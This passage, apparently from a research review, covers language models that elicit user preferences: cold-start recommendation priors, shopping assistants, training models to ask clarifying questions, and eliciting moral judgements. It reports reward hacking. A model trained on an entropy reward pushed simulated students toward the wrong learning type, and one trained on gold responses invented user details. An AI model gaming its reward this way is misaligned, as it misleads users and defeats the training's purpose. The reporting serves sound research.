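| London travel | 21.6 | 22.9 | 44.1 | 46.8 | 61.9 |
| Cars, United States | 33.6 | 48.9 | 47.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 46.0 | 41.6 | 44.6 | 43.6 |
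| Electric or petrol car | 48.5 | 41.1 | 49.4 | 55.9 | 53.5 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 27.3 | 48.3 | 40.6 | 48.2 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 66.1 | 56.1 | 65.9 | 62.7 |

When given the user's profile, Agentic-Priors was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than a prior centred on zero. The largest gains, about 37 points for Swiss travel and 40 for London, were that large partly because the zero-centred prior did worse than random guessing on both datasets. Random guessing would be right 35 per cent of the time for Swiss travel and 25 per cent for London, and the gains over it would be about 28 and 37 points.

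AutoElicit, an earlier method, asks a language model for the weights directly, using 100 differently worded prompts, and combines the replies. Agentic-Priors was significantly more accurate than AutoElicit on the London travel, electric car and beer datasets, and significantly less accurate on the Swiss travel dataset. The differences on the other three datasets were not significant.

With in-context learning, the same language model reads the profile and any earlier choices and predicts the next choice without a choice model. This method was less accurate than Agentic-Priors on six datasets, but the difference was significant only for London travel and credit cards. As the users made more choices, it fell further behind on four datasets, by up to 17 points. This agrees with the OPEN experiment, where a Bayesian model made better use of people's answers than GPT-4 did.

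### How much asking the guess saves

Agentic-Priors reduces the need for questions by giving the system a better starting guess, without asking the user anything. How much this helps depends on the task. For London travel, electric cars and beer, the uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after one real choice, so the guess reduced the number of questions needed by about one. For Swiss travel, American cars and credit cards, Agentic-Priors still led by 2 to 4 points at the last step that every user reached.

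Arcanjo and colleagues also compared the guess with priors fitted to other people's choices. Measured by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, the guess did as well as a prior fitted to a survey of roughly 6 to 40 people. Measured by accuracy, it matched a survey of about six people at most, except for beer. The guess would help a new service most with its first few users, before the service has data of its own.

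*LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) found a similar pattern in a test with real readers, though for new comments rather than new users. A language model supplied starting estimates of each comment's appeal, which Thompson sampling used to help decide which comments to show. The estimates raised the click rate most for comments that readers had seen 10 to 49 times, and the advantage shrank as more readers saw them.

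### When the profile misleads

Facts about the user made the guess better on three datasets and worse on four. Only one of the four losses was statistically significant, a drop in accuracy from 65.9 to 62.7 per cent for credit cards. The profiles for that task gave only age, gender and income, so a model could do little more than apply a stereotype. The London profiles, which raised accuracy by 15 points, included whether the person had a driving licence and whether the household had a car. Even with that average gain, the profiles could have made predictions worse for some people, such as a car owner who prefers to cycle.

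Real choices can correct a bad guess only if the prior is wide enough. When the researchers used the language model's own ranges of uncertainty for Swiss travel, they had to make them about 16 times wider before the system learned as fast as with the fixed spread. After six choices, log-loss fell only from 0.88 to 0.84 with the original ranges, but from 0.85 to 0.62 with the fixed spread. A traveller whom the model had misjudged would therefore get poor recommendations for longer. The choice of language model can also matter. Gemma-3-12B's estimates of amounts of money were implausibly large, and its log-loss was worse than with no information on two of the three datasets where the researchers tried it.

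Another remedy is to show users what the system has inferred and let them correct it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with 449 people who each made 20 choices between two films. A language model had identified ten dimensions of film taste, such as emotional depth and intensity of humour. A choice model limited to these dimensions was 6.8 percentage points more accurate than one limited to ten arbitrary dimensions. A choice model using ten dimensions from a standard statistical method was about as accurate, so the main benefit of the language model's dimensions is that people can read them.

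Two groups also saw three inferences after each choice. Accuracy rose by another 2.6 points in the group that could change each inference on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love", but did not improve in the group that could only keep or remove each one. Both groups still preferred the profiles that included their feedback, so a user's approval of a profile is weak evidence that it predicts their choices better.

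### Assistants that ask before they recommend

Some commercial assistants have asked shoppers questions before recommending anything. According to OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025), the shopping tool asked about details such as the budget, who the item was for and which features mattered. It then showed products that the user could mark "Not interested" or "More like this". It could also draw on earlier conversations, so not every user was new to it. OpenAI measured how often the products met the user's stated requirements, but did not report whether the questions improved the recommendations.

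OpenAI's later descriptions put less emphasis on questions. *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) describes users refining their results in conversation and comparing products side by side. OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* tells users to include their budget, preferences and requirements themselves. Neither document mentions an opening round of questions or announces that OpenAI has dropped it. Amazon relies on customers' shopping activity to tailor suggestions from its assistant, Alexa for Shopping (called Rufus until May 2026). That activity is less useful for a customer who has just joined.

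Gorgias, whose software answers about 200,000 shopper messages a day for online shops, has published more detail about when its assistant asks shoppers questions. In *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy*, Jarboui and Memari (2025) explain that a language model turns the shopper's latest message into a search, and another model scores the 50 closest products. The program converts the scores into shares that add up to one and calculates their entropy. If a few products stand out, the entropy is low and the assistant recommends one or a few of them, but if the scores are spread evenly, it asks one or two questions. A search for "nails" is broad in a shop that sells hundreds of nail products but narrow in a general beauty shop that sells only a few.

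This entropy measures how the request fits the shop's stock, not uncertainty about the shopper's tastes. It depends only on the shares, so 50 equally good matches and 50 equally bad ones get the same value. In a test on real customers, the method led to longer conversations than an earlier version in which a language model decided when to ask. The researchers treated longer conversations as a success, but they could also mean that shoppers had more questions to answer. The proportion of conversations that led to a purchase did not change significantly.

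Many shoppers may not need questions about their tastes. Jarboui and Memari classified the opening messages of a million conversations and found that almost 70 per cent were about a product's details, use or availability. Travel seems to be different. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) found that people used Wendao, the assistant on the Chinese travel site Ctrip, disproportionately for exploratory requests that are hard to put into keywords. Not everyone enjoys answering questions, however. *RecQuest* (2025) collected 515 conversations with real participants, and the average rating was 3.89 out of 5. One participant praised the chatbot's patient questions, while others were frustrated that they could not search by keyword.

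Answering questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before they saw a recommendation. Two of the three recommendations broke a requirement in the participant's instructions, for example that the lock could be installed within a week.

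The people who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. But they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were also more likely to accept a mistake about a part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, someone who had just said whether they wanted to install the lock themselves might be less likely to notice that the installation date was too late. The recommendations were also based on the participants' answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal recommendation.

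## 2024 to 2026: training models to ask better questions

GATE and BED-LLM both use a language model without training it further. GATE changes only the prompt, so the model keeps its existing tendencies, such as repeating questions or staying on one topic. BED-LLM improves the choice of question with a calculation outside the model, but this calculation is slow and has to be repeated at every turn. From 2024, researchers also tried fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, to make the model ask better questions without the calculation.

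The usual way of training chatbots may make them worse at asking questions. Developers reward a model for responses that human raters prefer, and *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) points out that this mostly rewards one response at a time. A complete answer then tends to earn more reward than a question that would have led to a better answer later. In a test by Wu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o asked for clarification for only 15 per cent of ambiguous questions.

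Good questions are harder to reward than good answers. A rater can judge a recipe by reading it, but a question such as "Do you cook on weeknights?" is worth asking only if the reply improves the recipe that follows. That depends on the user, the earlier questions and whether the model uses the reply. Training also takes thousands of conversations, so researchers use simulated users.

### STaR-GATE: learning from the best of ten conversations

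Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, combined GATE with an earlier technique called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), in which a model learns from those of its own attempts that led to correct answers. The method uses three models:

- The Questioner is the model in training, a small open model called Mistral 7B. It sees the user's request but knows nothing else about the user.
- The Roleplayer, Mixtral, answers the questions as a person described in a short biography.
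- The Oracle, GPT-4, sees both the request and the biography, and writes an ideal personalised reply called the gold response.

GPT-4 also wrote 110 biographies. The researchers took 550 everyday requests from a public collection, such as which wine goes with steak. They formed two training sets, each with 250 requests and 50 biographies, and kept 50 requests and ten biographies for testing. Pairing every request with every biography in the same set gives 25,500 combinations. One round of training goes like this:

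1. For each pair in one training set, the Questioner and the Roleplayer hold ten conversations, each with up to three questions.
2. The program measures how probable each conversation makes the gold response, and keeps the best conversation.
3. The Questioner writes its own response to the request, using the conversation that the program kept.
4. The program fine-tunes the original model on the questions and the response. It leaves out the Roleplayer's answers, so the model doesn't learn to imitate users.
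5. The fine-tuned model becomes the Questioner for the next round, which uses the other training set.

The selection rule in step 2 is:

s* = argmax_c log p_base(g | t, s_c)

Here t is the request, g is the gold response and s_c is one of the ten conversations. p_base is the probability that the original model, before any training, would write exactly the gold response after reading the request and the conversation. "Argmax" means picking the conversation with the highest value. Because the original model always does the scoring, a later Questioner can't improve its score just by becoming more likely to write in GPT-4's style.

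### Zara's job interview

One biography describes Zara, an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes. She learned to sail from her father in Croatia and exchanges mysterious letters with a stranger. She asks for help preparing for a job interview. The gold response tells her to review her research, check her internet connection because the interview will probably be online, and find a routine that calms her as sailing does.

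Before training, the Questioner asked Zara about the industry, the role and the company culture, and gave mostly generic advice, such as dressing professionally. After training, it asked about her background, her strengths and weaknesses, and what appealed to her about the employer. The Roleplayer replied that Zara sometimes struggled to express herself in non-technical language, and the Questioner suggested that she practise explaining her work to a friend.

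This is better advice, but the Roleplayer made up the difficulty, which isn't in Zara's biography. The gold response also mentions sailing and the letters, which have little to do with a job interview. A question about Zara's hobbies would make that text more probable, so the selection rule may favour personal questions that a real applicant would find irrelevant.

The trained model also asked for several things in one question, although the prompt specified a bite-sized one. The selection rule doesn't penalize length, and the Roleplayer doesn't simulate fatigue from long questions.

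### How much came from the questions

To test the trained model, Andukuri and colleagues gave GPT-4 a biography, a request and two responses, and had it pick the response that better suited the person. In 72 per cent of about 300 comparisons, GPT-4 picked the response of the model trained for two rounds over that of the original model. But GPT-4 had also written the biographies and the gold responses, so the result shows that training moved the responses closer to what GPT-4 would write or pick for a person, which may differ from what people find useful.

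The researchers also changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version | How often GPT-4 preferred it to the original model |
|---|---|
| Full method, two rounds | 72% |
| Trained model asks, original model writes the response | 57% at best |
| Full method, tested with Mistral 7B as Roleplayer | 65% |
| Full method, tested with Gemma 7B as Roleplayer | 62% at best |
| Llama 3 8B in all three roles, one round | 65% |
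| Training on gold responses instead of the model's own | Fell at first, then returned to 50% |
| Training on questions only | Fell with further rounds |

The second row is the most informative about questions because the original model wrote both responses. There, the trained model's conversations won only 57 per cent of the time, and this advantage disappeared after a third round. Much of the 72 per cent therefore seems to come from making better use of the answers. Andukuri and colleagues similarly suggest that the original model had not learned to use the conversation.

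Training on gold responses taught the model to invent facts. The Oracle had seen the whole biography, so its responses included details that never came up in the conversation. The model learned to add details too, and told Zara to practise her interview answers with a made-up pet python, Nimbus. Training only on questions taught the model to keep asking them, so it asked Zara two more when it was time to give advice.

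In another check, the Roleplayer answered from the wrong person's biography. Training still made the gold response more probable, but by less than with the right biography. The researchers attributed this to overlap between the biographies. For example, two of the invented people both enjoy cooking and music. Part of the measured improvement was therefore not specific to the user.

### The curiosity reward: a score for each turn

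STaR-GATE keeps or rejects a whole conversation, so a useless second question can survive between two good ones. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, instead reward the model after every turn. They assume that each user belongs to one of several types. During training, a separate user model reads the conversation so far and estimates the probability of each type. The simplest form of the reward is the rise in the probability of the correct type:

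r_t = b_{t+1}(u*) − b_t(u*)

Here u* is the user's true type, and b_t is the user model's estimate before turn t. The program adds this turn reward to the usual reward for the whole conversation. Without discounting, the turn rewards add up to the final estimate minus the first one, so extra turns alone don't increase the total.

Another version rewards any fall in the entropy of the estimate, without checking whether the estimate is right. This version doesn't need to know the true type, but it can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a student learns best from stories, and the only other type prefers hands-on activities:

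| What the teacher does | Probability of "stories", before and after | Reward for accuracy | Reward for lower entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how the student likes to learn | 0.50, 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Asks something irrelevant | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Insists on hands-on activities | 0.50, 0.05 | −0.45 | 0.71 |

In the last row, the teacher has steered the conversation until the user model assigns nearly all its probability to the wrong type, and the entropy-based reward gives the teacher more than twice as much as it would for a good question. Wan and colleagues observed this problem in training. Models trained with entropy-based rewards did very well with one type of student and badly with the other, and one teacher kept insisting on hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories. Models trained with accuracy-based rewards largely avoided the problem.

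The education test used simulated students. Google's Gemini compared pairs of conversations on how well they suited the student's learning style and on overall quality. All the accuracy-based rewards improved personalisation, but several lowered conversation quality. The version that rewarded increases in the log probability had the highest quality, and was significantly better than ordinary training.

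In the other test, the model was a health adviser that had to question a simulated user and then recommend an exercise strategy. The user's profile determined the correct strategy, so no judge was needed. The model succeeded 54 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning, 68.5 per cent after training with a reward only at the end, and up to 87.5 per cent with the curiosity reward. Wan and colleagues suspect that the end-only reward led the model to memorise links between superficial details and strategies, which didn't work for new users.

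This is a large gain, but the task suits the method unusually well because identifying the type almost determines the recommendation. For news, someone would first have to define the types of reader, and the method would then have the same limitation as OPEN's fixed list of topics.

### CollabLLM: simulating what comes next

Wu and colleagues don't use types at all. Their method scores a message by simulating how the conversation could continue and judging the results:

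MR(m) = E_future [R(past + m + future | g)]

MR stands for multiturn-aware reward, m is the message, and g is the user's goal, which the simulated user knows and the model does not. The average is over simulated continuations. The score R for a conversation has three parts:

R = R_task − min(λ · tokens, 1) + R_judge

R_task measures the final result, such as whether the code works. The middle term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the size of the penalty. R_judge is another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation is.

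In one example, a simulated user wanted a program to split a text file into words. The untrained model wrote code immediately and made several wrong assumptions, including that it should remove common words. CollabLLM, the trained model, first asked about the user's preferences. A reward for immediate helpfulness scored the code higher. A reward for correctness gave both messages zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Once the simulation included the next two or three turns, the question scored much higher than the code, because the user's answer led to a working program.

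Simulating whole conversations for every message would take too much computation, so the method simulates only the next few turns. Two turns gave a good balance between computation and results. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to write messages with higher scores.

"CollabLLM" reports an average improvement of 18.5 per cent in task performance over the best alternative, usually the same model prompted to ask questions. In maths, the trained model answered 16.5 per cent of problems correctly, compared with 12.5 per cent for the alternative. Engagement improved by 46 per cent, but a language model judged it, and the training had directly rewarded a similar rating.

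Wu and colleagues also ran a study with 201 people, who each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with CollabLLM, and people finished 10.4 per cent sooner than with the untrained model. They took longest with the model that was only prompted to ask questions. One participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

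CollabLLM also asked people to repeat things they had already said. The study required everyone to exchange at least eight messages, so it doesn't show whether people in a hurry would tolerate the questions. Participants also wanted help with writing, which is a different problem from predicting their tastes.

In a test on other material, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, compared with 16 per cent for the untrained model. But it also asked unnecessarily on 28 per cent of clear questions, up from 10 per cent. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes an alternative that scores each candidate question by the accuracy of the final answer, and trains the model to ask only when necessary.

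### Learning to do without the calculation

The training methods above do not use expected information gain, which BED-LLM calculates before every question. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a reward, as Kriz and colleagues did. "Amortising" means doing the calculation during training instead of during the conversation.

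Hartmann and colleagues trained two versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to play 20 Questions. For each position in a game, the model tries eight continuations of up to three questions. The program rewards each continuation as follows:

R = EIG(q₁) + (r₁ + 0.9 r₂ + 0.81 r₃) / 2.71

The first term is the expected information gain of the first question in bits, calculated as in BED-LLM. Each r is 5 for a correct guess and −1 for any other question. Later questions count slightly less, and 2.71 is the sum of the three weights. If the first question's expected gain is one bit, the reward is 1 + 0.79 = 1.79 when the third question is a correct guess, and zero when none of the three is. Training then makes continuations with above-average rewards more likely.

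The model rarely guessed at first, so the researchers left out the information gain for the first half of the training. They then tested it on animals and plants, neither of which was a training category:

| Targets identified within 20 questions (%) | Untrained | Trained | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, animals | 7.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| Smaller model, plants | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| Larger model, animals | 35.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
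| Larger model, plants | 11.8 | 13.6 | 21.0 |

The trained model was as fast as the untrained one, while BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long. Training more than doubled the smaller model's success rate, but the much larger model that Choudhury and colleagues tested gained only 4.2 and 1.8 points.

Some of the smaller model's improvement may come from guessing earlier rather than asking more informative questions. Hartmann and colleagues did not train a version without the information reward and leave separating the two effects to future work.

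They also had the models act as doctors who interview a simulated patient before answering a multiple-choice question. Accuracy rose from 46.7 to 47.6 per cent for the smaller model and stayed about the same for the larger one. They did not test preferences, which are harder to determine than the identity of an animal.

### From simulated users to real ones

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on simulated users helps it with real ones. Their model asks what a user wants in a picture and then writes a description for an image generator. To train it, they took a detailed description of a photograph, hid between one and 15 of its details, and let the model question a simulated user who knew all of them. The reward was the share of the hidden details that the model included in its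 final description.

With simulated users, the trained model recovered 78 per cent of the hidden details, compared with 28 per cent before training. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered about 14 per cent, no more than the untrained model. The improvement therefore came from the conversation, not from better guesses. The source of STaR-GATE's improvement is less clear.

In a preregistered study, 76 people each saw six photographs and tried to get the system to reproduce them. They used the trained model for three and the untrained model for the other three, and could stop answering at any time.

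| Average per picture | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity between image and photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got closer matches with fewer answers, although both gains in similarity were small. They also read and wrote more, because the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer. Some of the time saved may have come from shorter waits, since the trained model generated less than half as much text in total, including its hidden reasoning. Participants could look at the photograph whenever a question came up, but someone who is unsure what they like has nothing similar to check.

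### What each reward could wrongly encourage

| Method | What earns a reward | Possible bad habit |
|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE | Making GPT-4's ideal response more probable | Asking about personal details that don't matter to the request |
| Curiosity reward, accuracy | Raising the probability of the true type | Ignoring differences between users of the same type |
| Curiosity reward, entropy | Making the user model more certain | Pushing the user towards one type |
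| CollabLLM | A good result, little text and an engaging conversation | Asking needless questions that seem engaging |
| Hartmann and colleagues | Expected information and early correct guesses | Guessing too soon |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | Recovering hidden details | Asking long questions, or about details the user doesn't care about |

CollabLLM is the only one of these methods that explicitly penalises how much the user has to read and write, and it still asked needless questions. The others limit the number of questions or penalise each extra one, so the model can pack several questions into one. Rewarding results also doesn't guarantee that the model adapts its questions to the user. In a later test on new users, one trained model asked everyone the same questions.

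All these methods can also produce questions that work mainly on the simulator. STaR-GATE's advantage shrank when a different language model played the user, and Andukuri and colleagues suggest training with several Roleplayers. Making the simulator more realistic doesn't always help, however. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a second model on simulated users who could lose patience and stop answering. With impatient simulated users, this model recovered 66 per cent of the hidden details, while the model trained only on patient users recovered 69 per cent.

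The researchers' simulated users ran out of patience at random, whatever the model asked. Real participants stopped sooner with the better model, perhaps because they felt they had already told it enough. The researchers propose simulated users whose patience depends on how much useful information they have left to give.

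## 2024 to 2026: eliciting moral judgements

Training a model to recover the hidden details of a photograph assumes that the user has an answer ready, but people often have no ready answer to a moral question. In a 2024 comparison of moral and material preferences, Keswani and colleagues point out that moral judgements concern harm to other people and should be impartial, whereas a reader choosing an article only has to please themselves. Most readers have also picked thousands of articles, but hardly anyone has had to decide which of two patients gets a kidney. When a subject is unfamiliar, people tend to form their preferences as they answer, so their first few answers may differ from the view they settle on.

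Mistakes are also more serious. A bad article recommendation wastes a few minutes of the reader's own time, but if a hospital relied on a program that had inferred a doctor's views incorrectly, the mistake could harm a patient.

Keswani and colleagues illustrate the task with this pair of patients, who both need the one available kidney:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly dependants | 3 | 0 |
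| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 1 |
| Hours of work a week | 10 | 30 |
| Years of life gained | 25 | 25 |

Suppose a participant gives a patient 0.2 points for each dependant, 0.1 for each year of waiting and 0.08 for each weekly hour of work. Both patients would gain the same number of years of life, so this factor doesn't affect the choice. Patient A scores 1.9 and patient B scores 2.5, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 65 per cent chance that the participant picks B. Twenty cases later, the participant decides that working longer hours shouldn't give a patient priority for a kidney. Without the points for work, A scores 1.1 and B scores 0.1, and the chance that the participant picks A is 73 per cent.

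Methods such as OPEN treat every answer as an imperfect measurement of one fixed set of weights. Bayes' rule then counts the first answer as much as the latest, so the 20 earlier answers would still push the estimate towards favouring patients who work long hours.

### Breaking the assumptions of active learning

Keswani and colleagues used simulations to test whether carefully chosen questions are still better than random ones when each of active learning's usual assumptions fails: stable preferences, a model of the right form and little noise. Each simulated person was a formula, usually with random weights for three to 15 features. After each simulated person had answered up to 50 comparisons, the program predicted their choices in 1,000 new comparisons.

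The researchers tested two ways of choosing questions. One was much like Lewis and Gale's uncertainty sampling, and the other was a Bayesian method that picked the pair with the highest expected information gain.

To simulate unstable preferences, the researchers changed each person's weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 answers. Some people narrowed to a single feature, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to unrelated weights. Before the change, both active methods beat random questions. With five features, the Bayesian method often recovered well, and in one scenario with an early change it was ahead again within ten questions. Both methods had been choosing questions to suit the old weights, and with ten features and a later change they often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse.

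In the simulations where the model had the wrong form, the program assumed that each feature adds to the score separately. But some simulated people followed if-then rules, some gave a feature more or less weight depending on another, and others used information that the program didn't have. Chosen questions still helped when the mismatch was small, for example when only a few features affected each other's weight. When the simulated people followed if-then rules and there were few features, chosen questions did no better than random ones and sometimes did worse.

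The effect of noise depended on its source. If people weighed the patients consistently but sometimes slipped when answering, the Bayesian method still outperformed random questions, even when slips were common. If their weights varied from one question to the next, neither active method had an advantage at nearly every noise level.

These results show what would happen if people broke the assumptions, but they don't measure how often people do. Keswani and colleagues suggest remedies such as giving old answers less weight, but a designer would need to know in advance that views were likely to change. The simulated learners could only ask for a choice between two patients. A language model could ask directly whether work hours still matter, although these simulations didn't test that.

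### The same patients, ten times

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people change their answers when a question is repeated. Participants judged 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, but the patients' sides of the screen and the order of their features changed, which made the repetition harder to notice. Three of the six pairs were meant to be easy and three to divide opinion.

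The researchers ran two versions of the study and analysed the answers of people who completed at least half of the 600 questions, which left 19 of 30 in one version and 52 of 82 in the other. The larger version described patients by years of life gained, elderly dependants, waiting time, work hours and obesity, and showed each repeated pair twice per session.

In the larger version, people gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on the easy pairs, but only 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the divisive ones. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any of the six pairs. In the smaller version, only one pair really divided the participants, and they gave their usual answer to it 90 per cent of the time. According to the paper, participants across both versions changed their answers to controversial pairs around 10 to 18 per cent of the time.

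These percentages make people look more consistent than they are, because the lowest possible score is 50 per cent. Someone who answered the same pair 20 times by tossing a coin would give their more frequent answer about 59 per cent of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues tested three explanations. Haste doesn't fit the data, because people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. On one divisive pair, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the others. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either. People were 99 per cent consistent on one easy pair, even though its patients differed in all five features, as they did in the divisive pairs.

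The best-supported explanation is that people change their answers when the decision is close. The researchers estimated each participant's weights with the Bradley–Terry model and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. On the divisive pairs, people with a larger gap were more consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This evidence is partly circular, because the weights come from the same answers. If someone keeps switching between two patients, the model tends to give those patients similar scores.

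Close calls are a problem for active learning, which selects them because they reveal the most about how a person weighs one feature against another. If people only make more mistakes on close calls, the simulations suggest that a Bayesian method can cope, but weights that change from day to day would be a more serious problem.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for such changes by training a separate model on each session's answers and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger version, predictions from the same person's sessions on different days matched for 80 per cent of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73 per cent for two different people. For a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule, the figure was 89 per cent.

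That comparison probably exaggerates the inconsistency. Each model of the same person learned from only one session, while the models of different people learned from all of their sessions. Having less data makes the single-session models less accurate and their predictions more likely to differ. The simulated person also never made a mistake when the options were close, so the gap between 80 and 89 per cent includes ordinary mistakes as well as changes of mind.

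Some of the switching may not be inconsistent, because a participant who considers two patients equally deserving can pick either one without changing their view. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating important questions on different days. A single five-minute session, like those in the GATE experiment, can't show whether a moral judgement would last until the following week.

### What people say when they explain a choice

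Repeating a question can show that a person's answer has changed, but not how they reached it. To study that reasoning, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* The interviewees said which facts about a patient should matter, then chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained their choices. Two of the pairs came from the stability study, and the interviewees split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

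Half the interviewees used thresholds or otherwise didn't count a feature in proportion to its size. One considered only whether a patient had any dependants, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. This interviewee would give patient A, who has three dependants, no extra points over someone with one, whereas the weights in the earlier example would give A an extra 0.4. Some interviewees counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, after hearing that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

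Other interviewees ranked the features and considered the next one only when the patients were close on the most important one. Some added up points. For two interviewees, child dependants counted only if the children, or the patient, were young. A weighted sum can represent the points, but not a threshold or a feature whose importance depends on another. Most interviewees thought work hours should not count, but they disagreed about past crimes and unhealthy habits.

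Many participants said that weighting each feature best described what they had been trying to do, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. This is a practical reason to estimate weights from choices, as OPEN does, instead of asking people to state them.

Four of the 20 changed their minds while explaining their views. One had said that work hours shouldn't matter, then found themselves treating the hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of some judgements, and several people wanted more information about the patients. A survey that forces a choice makes such people assume the missing facts, and they may assume different ones next time.

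Keswani and colleagues conclude that surveys should be combined with short interviews, because a list of choices doesn't reveal the reasoning behind them. This supports GATE's use of open-ended questions. But the reasons people give may not be the ones that led to their choices, and three pairs per person were too few to test whether the stated rules would predict later choices.

### Models that can hold a rule of thumb

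Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built such rules into the choice model. Their approach first transforms each feature and then combines the results. With the Bradley–Terry formula as the second step, it looks like this:

p(A over B) = σ(Σ_j h_j(a_j) − Σ_j h_j(b_j))

Here a_j and b_j are the two patients' values for feature j, such as the number of dependants, and h_j is a rule that the program learns from one person's choices. In the ordinary model, h_j multiplies the value by a weight. In the new model, h_j can jump between zero and one dependant and then stay flat, or rise more and more slowly. The rule can also change with another feature, such as the patient's age.

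On kidney decisions, these models were at least as accurate as earlier ones. Any gain in accuracy may be small, but the rules are easier to check. A participant can confirm or reject the rule "any dependants count the same" more easily than a weight of 0.2.

People seem able to correct a program's conclusions about their moral views. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether users could correct inferences about their taste in films, and ran the same experiment on everyday moral dilemmas with 450 people. Each person made 20 choices about which action was more ethical or understandable. The language model had named ten dimensions for these choices, including privacy, social harmony and respect for tradition.

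| Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, compared with arbitrary ones | 8.1 | 6.8 |
| Users keep or remove each inference | 4.5 more | No gain |
| Users adjust each inference on a five-level scale | 2.3 more | 2.6 more |

Methods designed for tastes can therefore sometimes work for moral judgements. However, the program predicted other choices from the same session, which typically lasted 14 minutes, so the experiment avoided the problem that Boerstler and colleagues found between sessions. Everyday dilemmas may also be more familiar than kidney allocation.

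### Moral Graph Elicitation: looking for shared values

A questioning model can also help a group find values that its members would accept as a guide for AI. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, call their method Moral Graph Elicitation. It works like this:

1. Each participant picks one of three difficult requests that a chatbot might receive. One comes from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.
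2. GPT-4 asks what the chatbot should consider when it replies. If the participant answers with a slogan, GPT-4 can ask what good the slogan protects, when the participant has acted on it, or whom they admire for living by it.
3. GPT-4 turns the conversation into a values card, a short list of what to pay attention to in such a situation. The participant can edit the card until it looks right.
4. The participant reads three stories, also by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. After each story, they say whether that person has become wiser.
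5. If most participants agree, the program draws an arrow from the old value to the new one and records the context in which it applies.

The cards leave out anything that is only a means to an end. If someone is choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, being open that evening is only a practical requirement, while a place that allows a close conversation reflects something they value. A new value counts as "wiser" than an old one only if it clarifies what really mattered about the old one or balances it with something else that matters.

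The arrows form the moral graph. The program finds the leading values for a context using PageRank, a method designed to rank web pages by their links. If people judge value B wiser than A, and value D wiser than B, the support for B also counts towards D, which it would not in a simple count of votes.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes. The interview produced a card for 97 per cent of participants, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process. They also saw their own value in the graph, next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought its position was fair.

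These figures measure acceptance, not accuracy, and the film experiment showed that the two can differ. Klingefjord and colleagues didn't test whether a card predicted its author's later judgements. Some of the agreement may also come from good storytelling, a risk the researchers acknowledge, because they prompted GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Showing other participants the same two values in the opposite order could test this.

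The moral graph is meant to guide the training of a model that serves everyone, so it can't show what the next user thinks about abortion. The researchers also want to record when people move from one value to a wiser one, whereas a changed answer makes earlier evidence less reliable for a program predicting one person.

### When the model takes a side

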